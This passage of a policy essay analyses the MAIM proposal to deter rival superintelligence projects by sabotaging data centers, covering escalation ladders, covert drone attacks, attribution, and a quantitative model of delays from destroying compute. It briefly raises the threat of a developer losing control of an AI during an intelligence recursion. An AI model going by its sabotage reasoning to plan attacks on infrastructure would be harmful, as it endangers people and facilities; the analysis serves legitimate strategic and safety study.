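Some drones also got through air defenses. On the night of the Sasovo fire, Russia claimed to have shot down 399 drones. Even if that is true, the few that got through were enough to stop the data center. RUSI noted that in the Gulf, every interceptor fired at a cheap drone also leaves fewer for the next attack.

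Drones launched from inside a country bypass its border defenses, so defenses at the site matter more. Someone has to be ready at every site at all times, even if an attack never comes. In the United States, private companies are generally not allowed to jam or shoot down drones, so a data center's owner can buy sensors to detect them but has to rely on the authorities to stop them.

It is also unclear who should pay. In *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, Rajic (2026) urged policymakers to consider protecting the buildings that daily life depends on. RUSI asks whether governments should require protection for data centers that foreign companies own, and what those companies should owe in return. On October 11, the day of the third strike, Yandex changed its user agreement to disclaim liability for the effects of drones and missiles, which leaves its customers to bear that risk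 for now.

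## The proposal to deter rival AI projects by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a much-discussed proposal for governments to threaten attacks on data centers in peacetime to stop rivals from building advanced AI. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the AI data company Scale AI. The Iranian and Ukrainian strikes on data centers took place during wars and had other main aims.

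### Why a state might attack a rival's AI project

The argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that if only one state had it, that state could invent weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might escape the threat of nuclear retaliation. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use superintelligence peacefully. They would also have to worry that the developer might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone.

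The most likely route to such a lead is what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then grow until no one could catch up.

The last premise is that AI projects are easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that security at most AI companies is lax and that the supply of the best chips is fragile. They expect these weaknesses to last because fixing them would slow a developer down.

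If these premises are right, rivals will attack a bid for AI dominance whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. The policy is meant to make that danger more predictable. A government that expects sabotage should hesitate to start a recursion, and it may prefer inspections and agreed limits to a race that its rivals would stop it from winning. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to disable a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack.

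The political scientist James Fearon disputes the first premise in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organization RAND. He argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, so falling behind would be much less dangerous than MAIM assumes. Karl Mueller of RAND answers in the same collection that a government may attack because of what it believes about AI, even if the belief is wrong. Governments may therefore not stay calm, even though Fearon's argument gives them good reason to.

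### From spying to missiles

MAIM's proponents rank the possible attacks by severity. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* puts cyberattacks at the bottom, unattributed sabotage of data centers one step above, missile strikes two steps above that, and nuclear attacks at the top.

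Covert sabotage is thus an early step on both lists. It is meant to show the rival that others are worried and ready to go further, while giving the rival time to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja write that "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed".

### How exposed American data centers are

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Edouard and Jeremie Harris of the consulting firm Gladstone AI concluded that relatively cheap attacks could disable the leading AI data centers for months, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. They thought this was probably true even of sites still under construction for OpenAI's Stargate project, and feared that owners might be unable to retrofit dozens of sites. They also warned that Chinese parts used in a national AI project could contain hidden means of surveillance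 or sabotage.

The brothers spent a year on their research and visited a data center. But the public version of their report is redacted. This is sensible because the details could help an attacker, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the attacks would be as cheap or effective as the brothers believe. Gladstone is also paid to advise the US government on AI security, so it has some interest in finding weaknesses.

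Two other reports reach the same general conclusion. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says AI data centers are likely to be tempting targets for China and Russia, and American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) says security at the sites that run AI is falling further behind AI's strategic importance. Neither report tests Gladstone's estimate of months.

The attacks of 2026 come closer to testing Gladstone's estimate. Cheap drones stopped data centers in the Gulf and Russia, some for months, but these were long-range drones, and Yandex's supercomputers reportedly survived. The estimate is therefore plausible for damage to a building but doubtful for damage to the chips inside, and nobody has shown that a covert attacker could cause as much damage.

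### Knowing when to attack

A government that wants to stop a recursion has to know that one is coming. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the things a rival can most easily watch, such as chips and data centers, are an unreliable guide to progress. Better algorithms also matter, and they don't show up in satellite images. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less computing power than competing American models. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether great powers will recognize the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence.

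Arnold worries that American spies might miss a new Chinese design, or might see China buying chips for a nationwide cloud service and wrongly conclude that it is trying to build superintelligence.

False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones, because real bids for dominance would be rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that the rival is close to dominance, and that an intelligence service raises the alarm in 80% of the years when the rival is close and in 10% of the years when it isn't. The service would raise a correct alarm in 4% of years and a false one in 9.5%, so about seven in ten alarms would be false. These figures are invented, but the service would have to be extraordinarily accurate to avoid the problem.

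It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Abecassis points out that AI takes over research gradually, so a developer can advance in small steps without ever giving its rival an obvious reason to act. A rival that waits until AI does all the research may have very little time left. If it sets an earlier trigger, it will threaten ordinary commercial work, since a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too.

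Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a vague line can still deter. They note that nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never defined exactly what would provoke a response. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice if the grid went down and the only doubt would be how the United States would respond. With AI, the two governments might disagree about whether anything had happened.

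Inspections would help a great deal. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when its threat applies. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with ordinary spying and develop into a system of inspections. That could happen, but rivals would first have to get through the early years, when they would know least about each other and be most likely to attack by mistake.

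### Would the victim hit back?

Nuclear powers have reason to fear escalation if they attack each other's territory. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat of such attacks is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

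Covert sabotage looks like a way around this, and Mueller takes it more seriously than the other critics do. He thinks nuclear weapons probably discourage an attack large enough to cripple American AI, but that some smaller attacks would fall below the threshold for a nuclear response. Nobody can be sure where that threshold is. An attacker that expects to stay hidden is also very hard to deter with threats of retaliation. But Mueller says attacks small enough to hide may not achieve much, a serious problem when the aim is to hold back an entire AI industry.

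Retaliation in kind might not deter the attacker either. A country that is losing the AI race could willingly sacrifice some of its own data centers to destroy better ones. The victim would then have to threaten something harsher, and the attacker might doubt that the victim would start a larger war over a few buildings. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit itself in advance to massive retaliation. That makes sense against missiles, but after an attack by unknown saboteurs it could commit the United States to attacking the wrong country. It would also tempt a third state to stage an attack that looked Chinese.

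China may also see no need for sabotage. Mueller and Delaney both consider that it might prefer to follow closely behind the United States, copying or stealing what American companies develop. A government with that plan would want American data centers to keep running.

Delaney has tried to put numbers on the whole argument, for the case in which the United States leads and China attacks.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
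|---|---|
| China expects near-total loss of power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

These are one researcher's guesses, and the claims affect each other. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. His second claim also includes cyberattacks and missile strikes, so the chance that covert physical sabotage alone would slow American AI this much must be lower, probably much lower.

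### More secrecy and more state control

A sabotaged AI developer, like Yandex after Ukraine's strikes, would have good reason to disperse and hide its sites. Its government would probably take over its security and might soon take over the computers too, especially if too few survived to keep every company running.

Greater secrecy would make the rival's progress even harder to judge and so cause more false alarms. The effect of state control is less clear. It would give the program a bigger budget and a stronger military purpose, but a government that controlled all the major computers could also switch them off more easily if it reached an agreement with its rival.

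Hendrycks and Khoja see some benefit in forcing a rival to spend money on protection, since that leaves less for research. They also write that if a rival hardened its sites and refused to negotiate despite repeated sabotage, it would confirm its hostile intentions. The second point seems wrong to me, because any government would protect its data centers after someone set fire to one, whatever it intended to do with them.

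In the exercises that Abecassis describes, players representing the United States and China have commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both sides have kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not seen a game in which sabotage stopped development altogether. A handful of games is weak evidence, but it suggests that covert sabotage might become a routine part of the race, like industrial spying, without persuading anyone to leave it.

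The best part of Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is that many of these objections apply to any race for superintelligence. Fear, poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous even without MAIM. This is fair, but it doesn't answer the objections to covert attacks, because a government can choose whether to hide weapons in a rival's country, and hiding them there creates additional dangers.

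### A threat that has to stay secret

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge. A state with missiles can easily show its readiness by testing them in public and naming its potential targets. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) reports that after the strikes on Amazon, Iran's Revolutionary Guards issued a list of dozens of sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies. Iran could publish the list because a warning would not stop it from launching drones from across the Gulf. If it had hidden the drones near those sites, the police could have used the list to decide where to search.

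The steps on the ladder therefore differ in how well they work as threats.

| Step | Can a state announce the threat and still carry it out? | Would the victim know who did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | In general terms, since the victim can repair a weakness it knows about | Often not at first |
| Covert physical sabotage | In general terms, since the victim can search | Often not at first |
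| Missile strike | Yes | Almost at once |
| Open war beyond AI targets | Yes | Almost at once |

Denying an attack afterwards causes a different problem. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a developer that expects to lose its project has a reason to hold back no matter who is responsible. They are partly right, since a company that fears fires will be slower to put all its chips in one building even if it doesn't know who starts them.

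MAIM is meant to enforce a rule, but people can't obey a rule if they don't know how they broke it. After an unclaimed fire at an American data center, officials would have to consider an accident, ordinary criminals, a domestic protest group and several foreign governments. Even if they blamed China, they might not know whether it objected to a particular experiment, the size of the site or American policy on Taiwan. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage AI projects, because it cannot otherwise compete. If Washington slowed its research to satisfy Beijing, the sabotage could therefore continue.

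The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in a way that looked like faulty equipment. For a while Iran did not know it was under attack, which helped the sabotage but kept it from serving as a warning. Outside researchers discovered the worm in 2010, and Iran went on enriching uranium.

### Revealing part of the threat

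A secret weapon can deter rivals if they know it exists and only its details are hidden. The United States, for example, openly has submarines with nuclear missiles but keeps their locations secret. A state could try the same with sabotage by letting its rival know that it has the ability but not where, how or with whom it would attack. Ukraine and Israel have already helped make this threat credible for every other government by proving that such attacks are possible.

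The comparison with submarines fails in several ways. A navy can test its missiles in front of foreign observers, but a state that hid drones inside a rival's territory could not show them to anyone. Submarines can also hide legally in international waters, where a rival can look for them but can't search the whole ocean. The drones would be on the rival's own territory, where its police could search any warehouse.

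Even a vague hint would make the threat better known, but it would also encourage the rival to search, making the sabotage less likely to work. Suppose an attacker has five hidden teams, each with a 0.2% risk of discovery per month. The chance that all five stay hidden for a year is 89%. If a hint leads to searches that raise each team's monthly risk to 1%, that chance falls to 55%.

A sensible rival would also discount hints, because a government with no one in place could drop the same hints as one with thirty teams. To be believed, the attacker might have to sacrifice one of its weapons caches by telling the rival where to find it. That would prove that the attacker had once smuggled weapons in, but not that other caches remained, and it would give the rival's investigators a strong lead.

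A better option might be to keep the threat private, as the White House did when it warned Putin's aides about the parcel fires. A government could tell its rival in confidence what it objects to, commit one small act of sabotage if the rival ignores the warning, and privately admit responsibility while denying it in public. The rival would understand the rule, and its leaders would be under less public pressure to respond. This comes closest to the early steps that Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind. However, the attacker would have confessed to the leaders who can order retaliation, and would be trusting them to keep quiet. Private American AI companies would also have to know enough to change their plans, and they employ thousands of people who might talk.

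None of these answers requires hidden weapons. Once a state is willing to admit, even privately, that it will attack, it could usually send the same message at less risk with a cyberattack. The rival would also know that weapons hidden in its country are much better suited to a surprise attack than to a warning.

### If a nuclear-armed rival found the weapons

If Chinese or American police found armed drones in a warehouse near a large data center, they would have no way to tell whether the drones were intended only as a last resort against a dangerous AI project. Their government, having seen the attacks on Russia's bombers and Iran's commanders, would have to ask whether the drones were part of a plan to disable its nuclear forces or kill its leaders.

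The location of data centers makes this worse. Balents counts more than 300 in three counties of Northern Virginia, a short drive from the Pentagon and CIA headquarters. Drones that could reach those data centers could probably reach government buildings too. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should want data centers in remote places, partly to lower the risk of escalation. But companies have already built many data centers elsewhere.

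Officials might also fear smuggled nuclear weapons, which would be much worse than drones. Fearon notes that a country facing near-perfect missile defenses would have a strong incentive to smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory in advance. He mentions Ukraine's attack on the Russian air bases as a recent case of smuggling weapons deep into a country.

The government that found the weapons could still respond without going to war. It could expose the plot and expel diplomats, or it could say nothing and watch the warehouse in the hope of finding the rest. An early discovery in a quiet year might end that way. The danger would be far greater in the kind of crisis MAIM is designed for, when each side already suspected the other of being close to a decisive advantage. The government that found the weapons might conclude that an attack was days away, and the one that had hidden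 them might decide to use the rest before the police reached them.

An attacker could not easily reassure its rival at that point. If it said the drones were only for data centers, it would be admitting to the plot, and the rival would have little reason to believe it. Mueller advises against clandestine attacks on a serious adversary unless the attacker is prepared for exposure.

### Protecting the data centers instead

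Several RAND researchers would rather protect AI programs against sabotage than adopt sabotage as a policy. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and that both invest in spare capacity, dispersal and stronger defenses. He admits that promises alone would achieve little because the two governments trust each other so little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry, so that the country can survive the transition to advanced AI however it unfolds.

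Hardening data centers conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on them remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. But hardening against covert attacks conflicts less with MAIM than hardening against missiles does. A data center with good guards and a roof that stops small drones is still an easy target for a ballistic missile, so a rival with missiles can still threaten it. The rival loses only the option of a covert attack, which it could not announce and might want to deny.

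A supporter of MAIM could object that this removes an early step from the escalation ladder and leaves a worried government to choose between a cyberattack and an act of open war. That is a real drawback, although the government would at least know which of the two it was choosing.

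## How long the loss of data centers would delay a rival

MAIM can work only if sabotage delays a rival by a useful amount of time. Supporters and critics have argued mostly about politics, such as whether the victim would hit back, and much less about how quickly it could replace its computers. A quantitative model published in 2026 gives a rough estimate that even very large physical attacks on compute would delay the United States or China by about one to five years, and that an attack in the last year before superintelligence would delay them by no more than three.

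Most of that delay comes from also attacking the supply of new chips, or from repeating the attacks. A single attack on data centers alone would probably delay the victim by months.

### What goes into the model

The model starts with the amount of computation a developer would need to train a system of a given ability, such as a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. It then estimates when each country would have that much, counting better software as well as more chips. If a new algorithm halves the computation a task requires, the same chips count as twice as many.

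For hardware, the model combines a forecast of world compute with data on how existing chips are split between countries. China's share falls from about 14% at the start to 9% by the date of the attack, because the model assumes that the United States will partly cut off China's chip imports, smuggling and remote rentals. For software, the model assumes that progress depends on compute, since researchers need chips to run experiments and, increasingly, the AI systems that help them. Losing chips therefore also slows the victim's software progress.

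The user of the model chooses how much compute the attacker destroys, whether it also hits the chip supply, and whether it attacks once or repeatedly. The victim can leave its surviving chips with their owners or give most of them to one project. The delay is the difference between the dates with and without the attack. The software part of the model is probably the least reliable, because nobody has yet seen how fast research goes when AI does all of it.

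The model covers physical attacks in general and does not assess whether covert teams could carry them out. It leaves out obstacles such as police searches and drones that fail to explode, so its estimated delays assume that the attacker destroys every intended target.

### Minimal, medium and maximal attacks

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either 50–90% of a country's compute or much of the supply of new chips | Little delay from the loss of data centers, and a much longer one from the loss of supply if it comes early |
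| Medium | Both at once | A peak delay not much longer than from the loss of supply, but one that shrinks less if the attack comes late |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of new compute every month | The longest delay |

In the minimal scenario, the peak delay from attacking supply is nearly ten times the delay from attacking data centers. But an attack on supply works best years before superintelligence, when most of the chips the developer will need have not yet been made. By the time anyone has good evidence that superintelligence is near, the developer has already installed most of those chips. A government would therefore have to choose between an early attack that it could hardly justify and a late one that causes less delay.

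The model's author expects that an attacker would have to hit at least several dozen targets, and a single site may have several buildings. The author considers a Chinese attack on American compute almost infeasible because China would have to hit more sites than the United States would, with armed forces that are less able to reach them. An attack on the chip supply would also cut off chips that China depends on.

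### Why new supply erodes the damage

A simple calculation shows why destroying data centers does so little on its own. Suppose total compute doubles every *T* months and an attack destroys a share *f* of today's stock, once. If companies keep installing the chips they had already planned to install, the total after *t* months, measured in units of today's stock, is 2^(*t*/*T*) − *f*. It returns to its old level when

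*t* = *T* × log₂(1 + *f*)

With an illustrative *T* of ten months, losing half of all compute delays a rival by about six months, and losing 90% delays it by about nine. Losing all of it would cause a delay of exactly ten months, because the installations already planned for that period would add the same amount of compute without any replacement orders.

The real *T* is close to that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. This figure measures the computing power of chips sold each quarter, but if sales grow steadily, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. So far the total has grown somewhat faster. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts its growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022, or a doubling about every seven months.

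The table uses nine months and adds two cases that are worse for the victim. In one, new supply falls to half of what companies had planned. In the other, the attacker destroys 90% of new supply as it arrives, as in the maximal scenario.

| Share of compute lost at first | New supply as planned | New supply halved | 90% of new supply destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 months | 2.4 months | 9 months |
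| 50% | 5.3 months | 9 months | 23 months |
| 90% | 8.3 months | 13 months | 30 months |

An attacker delays a rival far longer by preventing replacement than by making the first attack larger. Destroying 10% of the existing stock and then 90% of everything new gains more time than destroying 90% of the stock once and then stopping.

A single attack also delays later goals less. Without an attack, the rival's total computing power would reach four times today's level in 18 months, and a 90% loss would delay that by less than three months. The rival would also lose the research it could have done in the meantime, which the formula does not include.

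### What the calculation leaves out

Software progress could make the delay shorter or longer. Developers will keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that some advances do not depend on big clusters in particular places, and doubts that sabotage would stop them. But developers test new ideas by running experiments, and they could run fewer after an attack.

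Investors and insurers might also be unwilling to back a building worth billions of dollars that a foreign state may blow up. The government would then have to decide whether to pay instead. The 2026 model assumes that the victim spends whatever it takes to keep to its original schedule. That is plausible, but not certain, for a government that believes it is in a race for superintelligence.

New chips could also be hard to get. CEPA describes bottlenecks at every stage, from chip factories and memory to electricity and grid connections. These shortages already limit growth to its present rate, so they lengthen the delay only if the attack makes them worse. But they would make it difficult for the rival to build faster than it had originally planned.

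Some chips would survive because they had not been installed yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of those were running. An attack on working data centers would miss the other roughly four million, although those chips would still need buildings and power.

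The nine-month figure is also a world average, and China's growth may be slower. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute through 2025. If China's stock doubled only every two years (a hypothetical rate), losing half of it would set China back 14 months. China may therefore have the most reason to sabotage its rival's compute, but also be hurt most by the same kind of attack.

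### Pooling what survives

A country that has lost most of its AI chips can give the rest to its best developer. In the model, the government gives that developer 90% of the surviving compute and of everything built afterwards, and the developer stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the effect of the medium attack. After some attacks on chip supply alone, the developer has more compute than it would have had without an attack.

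Any one AI developer uses only a small share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, more than any other developer. OpenAI used roughly half for research and training and the rest to serve its users. If the United States had 72% of the 16 million H100 equivalents then running worldwide, its total was about 11.5 million.

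| Share of US compute destroyed | Surviving US compute | 90% of it, pooled | Compared with OpenAI's research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8 million | 5.2 million | 6 times as much |
| 90% | 1.2 million | 1.0 million | 1.2 times as much |

On these figures, an attacker would have to destroy about nine-tenths of American compute to leave a pooled national project with less for research than OpenAI had by itself. The inputs are rough, and the leading developers have grown quickly since then, but the attacker would still have to destroy the great majority of the country's compute just to return the leading developer to the research compute it had before pooling.

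Pooling would take longer in practice than in the model, where it happens in the same month as the attack. A government would need legal powers to seize the chips, and the companies that lost them would object. The surviving chips would be scattered over many sites, and software written for one maker's chips often runs badly on another's. OpenAI alone has around a billion users, who would lose a service that many depend on at work. A government might well pool the chips in a crisis, but it would probably need months to get the full benefit.

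China may pool its compute before any attack. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects it to concentrate resources in clusters of 100,000 chips or more so that at least one Chinese developer can nearly match the Americans. If China puts those chips in a few places, they will be easier to attack. But a single owner can spread a project across many sites, and a government worried about sabotage has good reason to do so.

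### How concentrated compute is

Epoch AI reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

AI compute is much less concentrated by site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database that covered 86 sites in September 2026, which together held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The average site therefore held about half a percent of the world total. If every chip at all 86 sites were lost, new supply would restore that total in less than five months, assuming it arrived as planned.

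The largest sites, however, are growing faster than the industry. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while new capacity across the industry doubles every nine months. If both trends continued, the record site's capacity would grow by about 30% a year relative to the world's new capacity. Companies concentrate capacity at single sites because training slows down when it is spread over long distances.

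### Moving and spreading the work

Developers have started to rely less on a single site. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had joined two large AI sites about 700 miles apart to work as one system, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network that links such sites and shifts work between them as needed. NVIDIA also says that training across several data centers is becoming essential because the largest models need more power and space than one site can supply, though it sells the chips and so has an interest in the idea.

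Distance between data centers is mainly a problem for the first and largest stage of training. In the stages that follow, a distant site can generate practice problems or test a model's answers and send back the results later. As developers put more of their compute into these stages, they will depend less on any one building.

These links were built to get around shortages of land and electricity, and they don't necessarily protect against sabotage. A training run that uses two sites may stop if either fails. The developer would then have to restart it from a saved copy with fewer chips, or find room at a third site that was probably already busy. The links help most after an attack, when the developer needs to reorganize its remaining computing capacity.

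### What covert attackers have achieved

No covert attack has come close to the scale in the model. After eighteen months of preparation, Ukraine destroyed aircraft at two of the five bases it targeted in Operation Spiderweb. At that rate, an attacker that needed to destroy 36 sites would have to prepare attacks on about 90. Israel put far more teams into Iran, but they mainly cleared the way for its air force. Dozens of teams would also be very unlikely to stay hidden for long.

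Suppose a covert attacker matched Ukraine and destroyed two data centers. The world would make up the loss in about four days if each held half a percent of world compute, the average in Epoch's database, or in five or six weeks if each held ten times as much. Both estimates assume that the attack ruins every chip, so the delay could be shorter. Yandex's supercomputers reportedly survived much heavier drones than those Ukraine smuggled into Russia.

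A single developer would suffer more than the world as a whole. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, equivalent to doubling every six months. If a developer growing at that speed lost a third of its chips at one large site, it would need about two and a half months to get back to its old total. It could recover sooner by renting chips or by taking them away from its paying customers. Setting back one developer is a much more realistic goal for saboteurs than denying compute to a whole country, but an attack on OpenAI, for example, would not slow Google or other competitors in the same country.

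To keep a rival short of compute, the attacker must keep destroying new compute for as long as the rival keeps building it. In the maximal scenario, the attacker does this month after month. Russia and Ukraine can come close to sustaining such a campaign with long-range drones, but a covert network would have to start again after each attack.

### When a few months might be enough

A short interruption could still matter if it came at the right time, most plausibly during the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja expect, in which AI does AI research by itself. If the recursion made research twelve times faster, a five-month stoppage would make the leader lose as much progress as five years of research at the old speed. A delay that would hardly matter in an ordinary year could then decide who reached superintelligence first.

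Leads in AI are also short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight (downloadable) models, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months by October. If those gaps are a fair guide to America's lead over China, a five-month delay could erase most or all of it.

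The attacker might not need to catch up, because it could use the delay to protect its nuclear forces, or to offer the leader a deal while neither side had a decisive advantage. If the leader was about to lose control of its own system, a few months to find the fault could benefit everyone. An attacker that only wants this kind of pause needs to stop one project for long enough, which is much closer to what a covert attack might do than destroying 90% of its targets.

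But the attack would have to come in the right few months, which are hard for outsiders to identify, as the previous section described. A team hidden near a data center might have to wait for years and then act on a few days' notice. If it struck too early, the developer would rebuild before the recursion began and guard its next site much better. If it struck too late, the AI might already have found ways to do the same research with far fewer chips.

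The leader would also keep its people, its methods and probably a copy of its model. It could restart on whatever chips its government gave it, and a government would provide them in a situation like a recursion. Closing a four-month gap in published models is easier than matching a rival that still has several times as much compute. China would be trying to overtake the United States with about a seventh as many chips, and it would lose some of them if Washington retaliated in kind.

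The delay might also do far less good than a pause of the same length that both governments had agreed to. The 2026 model's author warns that an attack would push the victim to move its AI work into hardened sites under military control and to concentrate on defeating the attacker. Researchers would then have less freedom to work on safety, and negotiators would have less reason to trust each other.
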